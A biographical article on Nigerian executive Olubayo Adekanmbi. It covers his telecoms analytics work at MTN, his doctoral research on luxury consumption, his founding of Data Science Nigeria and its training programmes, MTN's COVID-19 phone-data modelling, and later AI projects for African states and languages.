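# Olubayo Adekanmbi: from telecoms executive to founder of Data Science Nigeria and EqualyzAI

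## Education, telecoms career and doctoral research up to 2016

Olubayo (Bayo) Adekanmbi is a Nigerian business executive and data scientist. He ran analytics, marketing and strategy for MTN, a South African group with mobile networks across Africa, and in late 2016 founded Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit that trains people in artificial intelligence. He later co-founded EqualyzAI, a company that builds AI for African languages.

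According to TechCabal's *My Life In Tech*, a profile based on an interview, Adekanmbi studied biochemistry at the University of Reading in England and then took an MBA. Rise Networks' *Olubayo Adekanmbi* lists an MBA from Henley, the university's business school, and the speaker page of PyCon Africa, a programming conference, mentions a postgraduate distinction from Reading. Neither names a first degree, so TechCabal is the only source for his biochemistry studies at Reading. Innovation Village's *Bayo Adekanmbi becomes new MTN Nigeria Chief Marketing Officer* also describes him as a chartered marketer in South Africa and a certified programmer in the statistics software SAS.

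According to TechCabal, his first job was as an analyst in a DNA laboratory. Friends thought his skill with data would be worth more in marketing, and in 2001 he got an introduction to 1-2-1, a Nigerian firm that collected consumer data for large companies. At the time, the firm mainly gathered data on smokers for British American Tobacco.

The date he joined MTN is less clear. According to TechCabal, he joined in 2009 in South Africa as head of analytics and strategy. An undated Rise Networks biography credits him with 13 years at the company. It was written while he was Chief Transformation Officer, a post he took up in October 2016. The biography also gives him 18 years of industry experience, while Innovation Village gave him 15 when he was promoted in October 2014. If both counted from the same year, the biography dates from about 2017 and his 13 years at MTN began in about 2004. Neither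 TechCabal nor Rise Networks explains the difference.

At MTN Nigeria, Adekanmbi rose from Senior Manager, Customer Insight and Information Management, to General Manager, Business Intelligence, according to Brandcrunch's *MTN appoints a Nigerian Bayo Adekanmbi as CMO* (2014). An unsigned blog post in the style of a press release, *Adekanmbi's Social Pricing Algorithm Excites the World at California's INSNA 2016 Conference* (2016), places him at senior manager level in 2011 and general manager level in 2013. He became Chief Marketing Officer on 1 October 2014, after MTN recalled his predecessor, Larry Annetts, to South Africa. Brandcrunch remarked that hardly anyone had expected a Nigerian to get the job. Later biographies call the post Chief Marketing and Strategy Officer.

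### The customer value and risk framework

MTN gave Adekanmbi its Yello Star award for what several biographies call a "Customer Value/Risk Management framework". According to Technext, a Nigerian technology news site, he received the award in 2013 and the work used machine learning, in which software makes predictions or decisions from patterns it finds in data instead of following hand-written rules.

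In the phone business, a framework with that name would normally estimate how much money each customer is likely to bring in and how likely they are to churn, or stop using the service. The company can then offer discounts to valuable customers who are likely to leave, rather than to loyal customers or those who spend very little. MTN's version may have worked this way, but this is a guess from the name. The biographies credit it with revenue growth of billions of naira, but they give no exact figure and no comparison with customers outside the scheme. Developing Telecoms' *Social Pricing for Emerging Markets*, a trade-press article, gives a different reason for the award, his "outstanding leadership skills".

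### Study leave

TechCabal dates the start of his doctorate to 2012, and for some years he shuttled between Lagos and London to work on it. In July 2015 a blog post, *MTN Nigeria's CMO, Bayo Adekanmbi, Wins PhD Fellowship Award* (2015), announced that he had won a research competition for doctoral students, run with the research departments of large companies. The prize included a fellowship, and MTN gave him leave. His thesis was then titled "Algorithmic Pricing Optimization for the Emerging Digital/Social Business Model". Marketing Edge's *MTN appoints Rahul De as CMO* cites a company statement that he would do his fieldwork in London and Mumbai. De stood in for him from 1 August, after four years as marketing chief of MTN Ghana, according to Innovation Village's *Rahul De replaces Bayo Adekambi as MTN Nigeria's Chief Marketing Officer* (2015).

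PyCon Africa dates Adekanmbi's leave from July 2015 to September 2016, which is closer to the "one-year sabbatical" in the 2016 announcements than to the two-year break in TechCabal's profile. The announcements describe a combined PhD at City University London and TIAS, a Dutch business school.

Adekanmbi later said that he returned to raw coding during the leave. He also took up Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. *Adekanmbi Olubayo*, a biography from his own organisation, Data Science Nigeria, lists a competition bronze and a place in the top 1% of more than 11,000 entrants in the Titanic contest, where the task is to predict which passengers survived. The bronze is the better sign of skill because the Titanic contest is Kaggle's practice exercise for beginners.

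### Customers who leave in groups

On his return he explained his research to two newspapers in nearly identical words. He told the ThisDay journalist Raheem Akingbolu, in *Adekanmbi*, that phone companies should manage churn "as a social event". When the friends and acquaintances who often call a customer stop calling, that customer's own spending is likely to fall next. A company that waits for the fall before sending the customer offers is acting late, and it is overlooking the friends who are making the decision together.

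Suppose Ada, Bola, Chidi and Dayo are friends on the same prepaid network. In February Bola buys a rival company's SIM card, and Chidi, who mostly talks to Bola, starts using one too.

| Who calls Ada (invented figures) | Calls a week, January | Calls a week, February |
|---|---|---|
| Bola | 10 | 2 |
| Chidi | 6 | 3 |
| Dayo | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

Ada still spends 1,000 naira a week in February, so a churn model that uses only her own spending would not flag her. But her incoming calls have dropped by 11 out of 20, or 55%, and a model that includes them would rank her as a higher risk. By March she has fewer calls to return and two friends who are cheaper to reach from the other network, so her spending drops too. Dayo is then the only one left. Giving Ada bonus airtime in March would do little, since it cannot bring Bola back. Under Adekanmbi's approach, the company would treat the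 four as a cluster and make all of them an offer when Bola's calls first decline.

Ada may leave because Bola did, or a faulty mast may be driving everyone on their street away at the same time. Falling incoming calls would predict Ada's decline in both cases, but a group discount would help much less if the mast is the problem. A company could find out which it is by offering the discount to some clusters, withholding it from similar ones, and comparing the results. Adekanmbi told both Akingbolu and Femi Adekoya, in *Data science, sharing economy will be the biggest disruptors soon*, that tests in five emerging-market countries had proven the impact of his telecoms model, but he did not name the countries or give any figures.

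### The social pricing recommender

The same information about who calls whom can also set prices. Adekanmbi presented a way of doing this in April 2016 in Newport Beach, California, at the Sunbelt conference of the International Network for Social Network Analysis. His model scores each of a customer's relationships on three things that he took from the network researcher David Krackhardt. *Adekanmbi's Social Pricing Algorithm* lists them:

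- Interaction is how often the two people return each other's calls and texts.
- Affection is harder to measure, and the model uses stand-ins such as the length of calls against the market average and the speed of a return call.
- Time covers how recent the contact is and how far back it goes.

Prepaid customers who are short of credit have a habit of "flashing" a friend, which means ringing, hanging up before the friend answers, and waiting for a call back. Adekanmbi suggested that how quickly the friend calls back gives a clue to how close the two are.

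Many phone companies already sold friends-and-family tariffs, which give a discount on a few chosen numbers. Developing Telecoms reported that MTN Nigeria was developing the new model and that it differed significantly from those tariffs. According to a patent abstract titled "Social Pricing Method", the difference is that the company's software scores the numbers in a customer's contacts list and recommends some as "priority numbers", which then earn discounts of different sizes. Data Science Nigeria's biography uses the phrase "uncalled-called numbers modelling", which suggests that the software also looks at contacts the customer has saved but does not call.

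That would make commercial sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ada talks to Dayo for 50 minutes a week at 20 naira a minute, earning the company 1,000 naira. If the company cuts the price of those calls to 12 naira a minute, she has to talk for more than 83 minutes a week before it earns more. A discount on calls to a cousin she never phones puts no existing income at risk. The 2016 announcement says the model raised revenue and kept customers active for longer, but not by how much.

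"Patent application" is a safer term for this invention than "patent", which some biographies use. PyCon Africa credits him with a "Data Science product patent". Data Science Nigeria calls him a "patent owner" on its page but describes the case as being at the "final approval stage" in the United States. The number on that page, US62400186, has the form of a provisional application, a placeholder that the US patent office does not examine. A list of US patent documents under the classification *H04M15/745* includes "Social Pricing Method", number 20190132712, dated 2 May 2019. The list does not include an inventor, but the description closely matches his. That number belongs to a published application, which does not show that the office granted a patent.

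### The doctoral thesis

He began to include luxury goods in his research while he was still on leave. In April 2016 he took a version of the model to the Monaco Symposium on Luxury, and he told Akingbolu that people in China had been interested in using it to track online counterfeiting. The finished work, *Alternative Channels of Luxury Consumption by the Low-Income Segment*, is entirely about luxury, and the repository of City, University of London dates it to 2023.

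The thesis is about young Nigerians on low incomes who use second-hand, rented or counterfeit luxury goods. Earlier researchers had mostly studied these three channels separately. Adekanmbi argues that poorer buyers move freely between them for the same reasons, and asks what such goods mean to these buyers and which attitudes best predict their use. The practical concern behind the research is that luxury brands may lose rich customers if everyone can carry their products.

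He began with two focus groups of eight people each, one mixed and aged 18 to 25, the other all women aged 26 to 35. He admitted only people who earned less than 1,000 naira a day, about two dollars at the rate he used. To get them talking, he showed pictures of Nigerian celebrities who had been accused of wearing fakes. One woman described a roommate who went to a wedding with a rented Gucci belt, a second-hand Louis Vuitton bag and a second-hand Bvlgari watch. Another participant said of the three channels, "They are not so different for us." Women seemed to care more about fitting in and protecting their self-image, and men more about usefulness, but this is weak evidence because there were only 16 participants and no men in the older group.

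From these conversations and earlier theory he built a scale that he called Alternative Luxury Consumption Readiness. It measures how ready a person is to use, promote and recommend any of the three kinds of goods, and it has five parts:

- pecuniary emulation, the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for copying the spending of richer people
- volitional consumption, which means choosing such goods knowingly and for a purpose
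- moral disengagement, or talking oneself out of any guilt
- conspicuous consumption, where the point is to be seen
- variety seeking, the wish to switch and try new things

He then tested the scale in an online survey, with a final sample of 559. His team recruited people face to face and paid each 500 naira in phone credit. He analysed the responses with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that treats things like "readiness" as hidden quantities behind the answers to several questions and estimates all the links between them at once.

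The model links attitudes to behaviour through readiness. Psychologists distinguish several purposes an attitude can serve for the person who holds it, and the thesis uses five: getting something useful, fitting in with others, expressing one's values, protecting one's self-image and making sense of the world. Four of the five predicted readiness, which accounted for their link with behaviour. Usefulness, which in the thesis includes the freedom to try out and enjoy luxury on one's own terms, was the strongest predictor of behaviour. The scale was also reliable and distinct from existing measures such as "counterfeit proneness".

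These results fit the idea that the three channels belong together, at least for the people he surveyed. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because everyone answered only once and the survey cannot show that readiness to buy a fake came before buying one. Someone who has already bought a fake may well describe themselves as ready to buy one. Adekanmbi acknowledges this and calls the arrow from readiness to action an assumption of the model.

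Data Science Nigeria's biography describes the doctoral research differently, saying it used data science algorithms to study how customers' social networks affect what they consume "in luxury and telecoms industry". Adekanmbi told Akingbolu that it was about "bandwagon consumption", or how people influence one another's buying. Social influence is a theme throughout the thesis, in which participants compare themselves with friends and celebrities, but the data are focus-group transcripts and survey answers, not phone records. Biographies from before 2023, including PyCon Africa's, call him a doctoral researcher.

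### *The Future Is Shared*

During the leave he also wrote *The Future Is Shared*, a book about the sharing economy, in which people sell the use of things they own but do not fully need. He launched it in London in July 2016 and planned a Lagos launch for 26 November. He gave Akingbolu the example of a driver with empty seats on a weekend trip to Ibadan. Strangers will pay for those seats only if some system gives each side a reason to trust the other, so the book extends his interest in social ties to people who do not already know each other. He thought Nigerians would take to the idea because they had long practised a form of it in *esusu*, a traditional way of pooling savings that banks were starting to put online.

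The year away also left him impatient with both academia and business. He told Akingbolu that academics were content to publish without worrying whether anyone used the result, while executives wanted a summary and had no time for detail. He proposed that companies send senior people back to university for long stretches and bring academics in to work alongside their staff. In October 2016 he returned to MTN Nigeria as Chief Transformation Officer, already working on a network to teach data science to younger Nigerians.

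## Founding Data Science Nigeria while at MTN, 2016 to 2021

Adekanmbi had the idea for the network in 2015, while he was on leave. He told TechCabal in 2019 that the leave had been a time of "introspection and reflection", and that he saw a chance to use his business experience, academic training and coding to help other people.

In 2016 he gave Adekoya an economic argument for it. He cited an estimate by MGI, McKinsey's research arm, that the United States would be short of 1.5 million data scientists. India already led the market in outsourced data science projects, and he believed that Nigerians could learn the same skills and bring in foreign currency. The figure he cited is too high. MGI's 2011 report on big data forecast a shortage of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills, and its 1.5 million figure was for managers and analysts able to use data in decisions. The smaller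 shortage still left plenty of work for a country with few specialists. But a shortage abroad can also draw trained people away, and Nigeria would become an outsourcing centre only if enough of them stayed.

His other reason was moral. He told Adekoya that he owed the next generation a chance to learn what he had learned, and told TechCabal that Nigerians with a privileged education and career "must go into the trenches". He thought young Nigerians had plenty of raw talent but lacked institutions to develop it. He said that even internet fraud took some intelligence, and that a better system could turn the fraudsters into cybersecurity experts.

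He planned the first workshop for the afternoon of 26 November 2016, the day of his Lagos book launch. Uyi Stewart, a Nigerian chief scientist at IBM in the United States, was to lead it. The panel was to include Iyinoluwa Aboyeji, a founder of the software training company Andela, and Seun Onigbinde of BudgIT, which publishes simplified government budgets. Adekanmbi wanted members to learn by competing on Nigerian problems such as predicting traffic, raising crop yields and using tweets to prevent crime. According to TechCabal, Data Science Nigeria (DSN) started in December 2016 as a non-profit registered in the United States.

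### The job at MTN

As the new Chief Transformation Officer, Adekanmbi worked on Ignite, a large internal programme that MTN had launched in the third quarter of 2016 to make the group more efficient and profitable, beginning in South Africa and Nigeria. He ran the Nigerian transformation office, according to Engineering News' *MTN appoints executive for group transformation*. Technext also credits him with leading work on electronic SIM cards, a 5G trial, the purchase of radio spectrum and ways to earn money from MTN's data.

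He explained the last of these to Karen Kühlcke in January 2018, in *Technology Should Match Artificial and Native Intelligence in Real Time*. A phone company has data on where its customers go and what they spend, so it can sell identity checks and risk scores to lenders, or help other businesses make offers to people nearby. He added that anonymity, privacy and permission had to take precedence over any such use. Two years later, campaigners questioned MTN on the same points.

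By 2019 DSN had ten staff, and he was involved in its operations almost daily. He told TechCabal that he could not have combined the two jobs without MTN's support, though the profile does not describe that support. At least one MTN colleague also taught for DSN. Usoro Usoro, who ran MTN's digital financial services, spoke at the 2017 bootcamp.

### From a free class to the bootcamp

Adekanmbi told Kühlcke that people learned best in pairs and with some competition, but also needed mentors and real problems to work on. DSN matched students with professionals who coached them by email and phone, and companies such as the lender OneFi supplied raw data for DSN's contests.

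By 2019 a beginner could take free classes at DSN's AI Hub in Yaba, a technology district of Lagos. Data Science Nigeria's *Annual Report July 2018* (2019) gives the timetable. School-leavers waiting for a university place came on Mondays and Thursdays for ten classes in Python programming and machine learning. There was a deep learning class on Tuesdays, and adult beginners came on Wednesdays. Students had to bring their own laptops, which must have kept some people away. Professionals from banks, oil companies and consumer goods firms had practical classes on Saturdays.

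The next step was a Kaggle competition. In 2019 students had to predict staff promotions to get into that year's residential bootcamp, and they could prepare by following a 100-day machine learning course on YouTube and discussing it on Slack at weekends. TechCabal reported that the bootcamp had about 150 places and that contest entries sometimes reached a thousand. Such a contest is cheap to run and applies the same standard to every campus, but it favours students with a good computer and steady electricity.

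The bootcamp ran for six days in Lagos with all expenses paid, according to ITPulse's *More companies sign on to data sciences boot camp* (2019). Attendance may have been higher than planned. In *Supporting Artificial Intelligence with geospatial data in Nigeria* (2019), GRID3, a mapping programme that taught there, reported close to 200 delegates. The top two in a contest between campuses won scholarships for master's degrees at Stellenbosch University in South Africa.

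Some students progressed quickly. According to a press release, ITPulse's *OAU Undergraduate, Adeola wins Data Science Nigeria Bootcamp Hackathon* (2017), Adeola Balogun, a computer science student at Obafemi Awolowo University, won the hackathon at an earlier bootcamp three weeks after taking up data science, though she already knew Python. The accountancy firm KPMG sponsored another contest at the event, in which participants had to sort bank customers into groups without any labels, and the best could earn internships.

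### Outside Lagos

DSN ran a shorter travelling course called AI Invasion. In 2019 its tutors taught in 30 cities for five days each. More than 70 cities had offered to host them, according to DSN, and some of the volunteer tutors were former students. Undergraduates could continue learning in campus "AI+" clubs, which DSN had set up at 18 institutions by mid-2020.

At each stop the tutors left an AI Knowledge Box, a 2-terabyte hard drive with 10,141 lecture videos from universities and conferences around the world. DSN staff spent three months finding and sorting the videos, and each box cost 80 dollars to make. Downloading 2 terabytes at a steady 5 megabits per second would take about 37 days. A club with a computer and electricity could use the box without internet access.

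DSN gave the boxes away. Adekanmbi told TechCabal that it had distributed 2,000 in Nigeria and sent others to Kenya, Ghana and the Gambia, and that he hoped to make 5,000 the following year. At the same unit price, those 5,000 would have cost 400,000 dollars. A later version held 4 terabytes and more than 17,000 videos. The box solved the problem of access, but students who got stuck still needed someone to ask, which is one reason the clubs mattered.

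### Books for beginners and children

DSN offered beginners a free e-book, *Artificial Intelligence for Starters*. It included 99 examples of AI in use and contributions from experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. TechCabal gives the title as *Artificial Intelligence Simplified*.

Adekanmbi also wrote a textbook on AI and Python for primary and junior secondary schools, which he launched in Lagos on 19 November 2019. DSN describes it as the first of its kind in Africa. The next month DSN trained 121 teachers from 83 schools and gave each school free copies, according to its *Annual Report July 2019* (2020). The teachers also tried tools for practising code on a mobile phone, meant for schools without enough computers. Companies bought copies of the textbook in bulk for pupils, and DSN began visiting public schools in Lagos, Kano and Niger states before the COVID-19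 lockdown interrupted the visits.

### One million in ten years

Adekanmbi's goal was one million "AI talents" in ten years. In 2017 he had talked about winning 10% of the world market for outsourced data analysis. By 2019 DSN also wanted Nigeria to be among the top ten countries for AI talent and knowledge. For AI Expo Africa, a trade show where he gave a keynote in 2020, he described the country's 200 million people and median age of about 18 as its great advantage.

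One million in ten years means 100,000 a year on average. DSN's two annual reports give these totals:

| DSN's own count | July 2018 to June 2019 | July 2019 to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Online students who took at least one class | 12,234 | 22,446 |
| Hours of free classes | Over 2,000 | Over 3,000 |
| Downloads of the free e-book | 300,000+ and 500,000+ both given | Over 1 million |

How close DSN was to its goal depends on what counts as a talent. A download takes seconds, and a student who attended one online class may have learned very little, so completion figures are more useful. In February 2020 DSN began a six-week course in 17 cities for more than a thousand students. Of these, 241 completed the Kaggle contest at the end, fewer than one in four. It was the first Kaggle contest for 233 of them, so DSN was clearly reaching beginners. In the year to June 2019 DSN also counted 310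 job placements, internships and project roles. That figure is a much closer measure of what Adekanmbi had promised in 2016, though it mixes permanent jobs with short projects.

### Fewer women at each level

Adekanmbi gave TechCabal the balance of women and men in three of DSN's programmes:

| Programme | Female : male |
|---|---|
| Children's summer class | 45 : 55 |
| Pre-university classes | 20 : 80 |
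| Kaggle competitions | 5 : 95 |

These are different groups, so the figures do not show that girls who enjoyed the summer class later gave up. Parents probably choose a summer class for their children, whereas a school-leaver decides for herself. But the last ratio directly affected the bootcamp. If DSN had simply taken the top 150 from a field that was 5% female, and women had scored as well as men, only seven or eight women would have got in.

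DSN responded with a rule that at least 40% of places in its competitive programmes should go to women, outside the competition. In 2019 it gave women extra places, a separate career session and a prize for the best female data scientist. The winner, Sarah Adigwe, received a grant to travel to a research conference. DSN also paid for Opeoluwa Iwashokun, who had built a palm-recognition system for Android phones, to attend that year's conference in Nairobi. In May 2020 it started a mentoring network, Ladies in AI. A quota can change who attends within a year but does little about the reasons so few women entered the contest, which the mentoring and school programmes had a better chance of addressing.

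### Paying for it

DSN's free classes, hotels and hard drives were expensive. "We are very heavy on expenses," Adekanmbi told TechCabal, adding that DSN needed other income to rely less on grants and sponsorship. It had begun consulting for multinationals, which also gave students places to intern.

Over the next year DSN trained senior staff at Shell's Nigerian business and officers from the army's finance school, and it recruited data scientists for other companies. Some of the new consulting work still depended on donors. The Gates Foundation paid for a project to combine the Lagos statistics bureau's data sources and another to test whether members of the public could collect reliable information on health services.

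### Awards

Adekanmbi's best documented award of these years is the 2019 Maathai Impact Award from the Deep Learning Indaba, which brings African machine learning researchers together every year. *Outcomes of 2019 Kambule and Maathai Awards* (Shakir, 2019) cites his role as "founder and key driver" of DSN, which trained Nigerian data scientists and strengthened the wider African field. According to Technext, the prize was 70,000 Kenyan shillings, an invitation to speak at the Indaba in Nairobi and a trip to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in Canada. DSN itself describes the award as Africa's highest in AI.

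Corinium, which runs events for data executives, also honoured him, but biographies differ on the size of its list. GSMA's *Dr Olubayo Adekanmbi* places him in a top 50, while Data Science Nigeria's *Our Founder* and Technext place him in a top 100. The larger number matches the list's title, *2020 Global Top 100 Innovators in Data & Analytics* (Corinium, 2020).

DSN itself is the source for his other honours. It dates his selection as one of the Most Influential People of African Descent to 2017 on its current page, but places him in the "Class of 2018" in an older biography. It also lists a 2019 innovation award from a Canadian and Swedish programme on AI for development, and a 2020 best poster prize at a conference on economics and computing, for work on trust and financial inclusion.

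### Collecting African data

Adekanmbi told TechCabal that he was worried about "AI-powered discrimination". Google, IBM and Microsoft had released tools for testing whether a model treats groups fairly, but he thought it mattered more for Africans to be represented in the data and in the places where people build AI, and he said somebody had to collect Nigerian data.

One of his examples from 2018 helps to explain why. He told Kühlcke that the lender Tala had found that saving more than 40% of phone contacts with both a first and a last name was a strong sign of a reliable borrower. If a lender applied that rule in a town where most people save numbers as "Mama Chidi" or "Emeka Plumber", its model would reject good borrowers, and the lender could not discover the mistake without repayment records from the town. A fairness test would not reveal it either if the test data included nobody from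 the town.

DSN built an Android app, DataCrowd, to collect such data. Volunteers use it to send text, pictures, sound or video, offline if necessary, and the app checks that they are at the place they are reporting on. In a pilot with the World Bank, volunteers visited public projects to see whether each one existed and what state it was in, and asked residents for their views. DSN's researchers also released a set of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, each labelled with the feeling it expressed, because software trained on standard English can misread Pidgin.

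Local collection can leave people out too. An app that relies on volunteers with smartphones will tend to gather more data from towns than from remote villages. Adekanmbi argued that the data for a sensitive system had to be as comprehensive as the problem the system was meant to solve.

### Phone data and COVID-19

In April 2020 Adekanmbi had a chance to use MTN's own dataset, one of the largest in Nigeria. He and Mazen Mroue, MTN Nigeria's chief operating officer, presented a plan to the country's 36 state governors, according to the Nigeria Governors' Forum's *Governors, MTN partner to use data to halt spread of COVID-19*. The governors agreed to use MTN's model of how vulnerable each state was to the virus, and MTN did the work for free.

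*Using mobile big data to support emergency preparedness* (Gilbert, Adekanmbi and Harrison, 2021) gives the fullest account. It was written for MTN and GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, by people who took part or worked closely with those who did. Joanne Gilbert of GSMA wrote the first draft, and Adekanmbi reviewed and edited it.

MTN's first task was to forecast how many people might fall ill in each state:

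1. It estimated the population from anonymous, aggregated phone locations. Suppose the network found 600,000 MTN customers in a state where it had 40% of the market. Dividing by 0.4 gives 1.5 million mobile customers, and MTN then scaled up to the whole population. It added public data on age, because older people were at greater risk.
2. It used roaming records to count how many customers from each state had been to China, South Korea, Italy, Britain or the United States, which already had cases.
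3. It measured travel between states from phone movements, and assumed that crowded and well-connected places would have more transmission.
4. It put these risks, together with official case numbers, into an SEIR model, which divides people into susceptible, exposed, infected and removed (recovered or dead).
5. It compared the worst-case result with World Health Organization guidelines to estimate what medical resources each state would need.

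In the standard SEIR model, the number of people newly exposed each day is β × S × I / N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the rate at which an infected person passes on the virus. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S / N is close to 1 and new exposures are roughly β × I. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting count of infected people. If a state has 500 infected people but has found only 100, a forecast based on the official count starts at a fifth of the true number.

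Testing in Nigeria was limited and many people treated themselves, so the team could not compare its worst-case forecasts with what happened. State health commissioners received the results on a dashboard, but nobody knows how accurate the forecasts were.

The second task was to find people whom the lockdown had left without money. MTN looked at airtime purchases and mobile money transfers. Low totals suggested a poor area, and a sudden fall suggested that people there had lost income. But many Nigerians have SIM cards from several companies, so someone who spends little with MTN may spend more elsewhere. MTN tried to correct for this with public data on each area. It then gave state officials maps and lists of coordinates, and the officials said the results matched their local knowledge. This is fairly weak confirmation, because the officials had already seen MTN's results when they gave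 their opinion.

In Lagos, a technology company called Softcom used the work to direct donations through a crowdfunding scheme, HelpNow. The partners classed 2 million people in the state as vulnerable. By 20 October 2020, the scheme had given 5,000 naira each to 2,423 of them, or roughly one in 825, for a total of about 12 million naira (32,000 dollars). By then, finding money was a much bigger problem than finding people in need. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the project, put together in a hurry, had no measurable targets.

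The plan also met opposition within days. Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group, argued that MTN had no right to pass on customers' data without their consent, as ThisDay's *Group Faults Planned Use of Subscribers' Data in COVID-19 Fight* (2020) reported. MTN replied that it would give the governors only anonymous totals. But Adeboro Odunlami, the group's legal officer, told ITWeb Africa that sharing data was acceptable if it could not identify anyone (*MTN Nigeria denies sharing identifiable user data*). She wanted MTN to tell its customers what it was sharing.

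Part of the worry was about the project's purpose. Ilori and Adegoke (2020), in *How to protect Nigerians' personal information while combating COVID-19*, listed contact tracing among its aims, and tracing requires information about individuals. The work Gilbert and colleagues describe did not include contact tracing. A total for a whole state reveals almost nothing about any one customer. The coordinates of poor neighbourhoods are more sensitive, and how much they reveal about individuals depends on how many phones are in each cluster.

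MTN had analysed call records before, but only in academic projects covering small areas and short periods. The pandemic work used three to four months of data from the whole country, and the telecoms regulator approved it. Afterwards MTN began setting up a permanent team, AI for Social Good, to prepare for later epidemics and natural disasters.

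## From Airtel Africa to AI projects and advisory posts, 2022 to 2024

Adekanmbi next worked for Airtel Africa, a rival of MTN with mobile networks in 14 countries. He joined its Executive Committee in December 2021, according to the company's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022* (2022). Nigerian news sites announced the move in February 2022, for example in *Olubayo Adekanmbi Joins Airtel Africa As Chief Strategy, Partnership And Sustainability Officer* (Okeowo, 2022). Neither source gives the date he left MTN.

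As chief strategy, partnerships and sustainability officer, he reported to the chief executive, Segun Ogunsanya, and was responsible for innovation, strategic investment, partnerships and efficiency across the group. He also had to deliver a sustainability strategy that Airtel Africa had published in October 2021, before he arrived. Its nine workstreams included greenhouse gas emissions, the supply chain, financial inclusion and access to education. He sat on the Sustainability Committee, which met monthly while the company prepared its first sustainability report.

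Airtel Africa's previous annual report, dated 10 May 2022, still included him. By 10 May 2023 he was no longer on the Executive Committee and the post of head of strategy and sustainability was vacant, according to the company's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023* (2023). So he left during those twelve months, after 17 months at most, but neither report gives a date or a reason.

No source gives the date Adekanmbi began running DSN full time. The first firm date is May 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed DSN as his affiliation.

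### Products to pay for the teaching

At about the same time, DSN changed how it funded its work. In a 2022 interview with Afolabi, *I ventured into Artificial Intelligence to help shape the future of Nigeria*, Adekanmbi said that DSN had adopted a "dual business model" after its fifth anniversary. A new company, DSN AI Innovation Limited, would develop AI for finance, education and medicine in Nigeria and the United Kingdom, and its income would help pay for the free classes. This was his response to a concern he had in 2019 about relying on grants and sponsors. The non-profit also took the name Data Scientists Network.

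He told Afolabi that DSN was halfway to its target of one million AI talents, because more than 500,000 people had been through its programmes. Like DSN's earlier totals, this count is weak because it treats every learner as a talent. He said the next step was to have the people DSN had trained work on products.

In January 2022 the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which works with UNESCO, included two of those products in a list of 100 AI projects that support the United Nations' development goals. It classed DSN's adaptive learning engine as "promising" and its prescription reader as "early-stage".

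The learning engine is for pupils who lack internet access or a device that can use it. They listen to audio classes and answer questions by text message, and the software predicts what each pupil needs and recommends the next lesson. Suppose a girl gets five out of six questions right on whole numbers but only one out of six on fractions. The engine could send her another class on fractions, whereas a radio lesson would move on for everyone. However, her text-message answers can show that she is stuck but give little information about why.

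Adekanmbi said the Mastercard Foundation had supported the engine to provide remedial lessons to over eight million learners while the pandemic kept schools closed. He did not say how many completed a class or how much they learned.

The prescription reader turns a photograph of a doctor's handwriting into text, so that the person handing out the medicine does not have to guess. Its errors matter more than those of most text recognition software, because if it misreads 5 milligrams as 50, the patient gets ten times the dose. The interview gives no error rate.

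GSMA credits Data Science Nigeria (DSN) with five products in the IRCAI lists for 2021 and 2022 but does not name them. DSN's biography of Adekanmbi mentions another of its products, Spoton.ng, an addressing system that links phone numbers to GPS coordinates. This could help a courier or an ambulance find a house with no formal address.

Data Science Nigeria's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes how DSN tested another product, a chatbot that answers women's questions about family planning and sexual health. DSN and its partners, DKT and Tulane University, tried an early version with 35 women aged 15 to 40 in Ifako-Ijaiye, a part of Lagos. The group included students, married women and pregnant women. A test this small can show where the wording confuses or offends people, but not whether the chatbot changes what women do.

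### The Gates Foundation grant

In 2023, Adekanmbi won a Grand Challenges award from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation for using large language models to improve access to financial services. According to Data Science Nigeria, the project was among the top 50 of more than 1,300 proposals.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Suppose the text is "She paid the money into her bank account", and after "bank" the model gives "account" a probability of 0.2. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that "account" gets a slightly higher probability next time. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can write whole passages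 one token at a time. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions.

This method needs a lot of text, so LLMs tend to work less well in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, which have millions of speakers but far less online text than English.

Language is also one of the obstacles to financial inclusion, which means getting useful accounts, credit and insurance to people who lack them. A market trader who keeps no written accounts has nothing to show a lender. If she reads little English, she may also struggle to compare two loans. Neither Data Science Nigeria nor GSMA describes the tool that Adekanmbi proposed, but an LLM could help such a trader in the following way:

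1. She leaves a voice message in Hausa saying that she sold 12 bags of rice at 1,500 naira each and that Musa still owes her 4,000 of it. (The figures are invented.)
2. Speech recognition software turns the message into text, and the LLM picks out the quantity, the price and the debt.
3. An ordinary program does the sums, which come to 18,000 naira in sales and 14,000 in cash.
4. The system reads the entry back to her and saves it only if she agrees.

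After six months she would have a sales record to show a lender. The last step is important because LLMs can produce plausible but false figures. A wrong entry could lead a lender to refuse her a loan, or to give her one she cannot repay.

DSN had already worked on a related problem. Adekanmbi told Afolabi about an application that helps people recognise messages from fraudsters posing as bank staff. A poster about the application won second prize at the Deep Learning Indaba in Kenya.

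Neither biography gives the size of the Gates grant or reports any results. The selection probably means that the reviewers liked the proposal, but it is not evidence that the tool worked.

### Work for state governments

DSN also began to build systems for Nigerian states. Its largest such project was in Edo, in the south, where it used DHIS2, an open-source platform designed for health data, to bring together the records of several ministries. DSN reports that its staff moved old spreadsheets into the system, linked it to the state's maps and trained officials to run it. They also built a tool for comparing scenarios and a chatbot that lets people ask for figures in ordinary language.

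Another system in Edo issues digital school certificates. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and by February 2025 the state had used it to produce more than 720,000 certificates. Employers can check a certificate immediately, which makes forgery harder. The benefit depends on how many employers do this, which the total does not measure.

For Lagos State, DSN developed LLMiner, which uses an LLM to answer questions about government documents. It searches the state's own files for relevant passages, then the LLM uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. This makes invented answers less likely and lets officials check the original. The search can still find an old policy and miss the one that replaced it, so DSN included version tracking. In its 2024/2025 report, DSN described LLMiner as developed but not yet in use.

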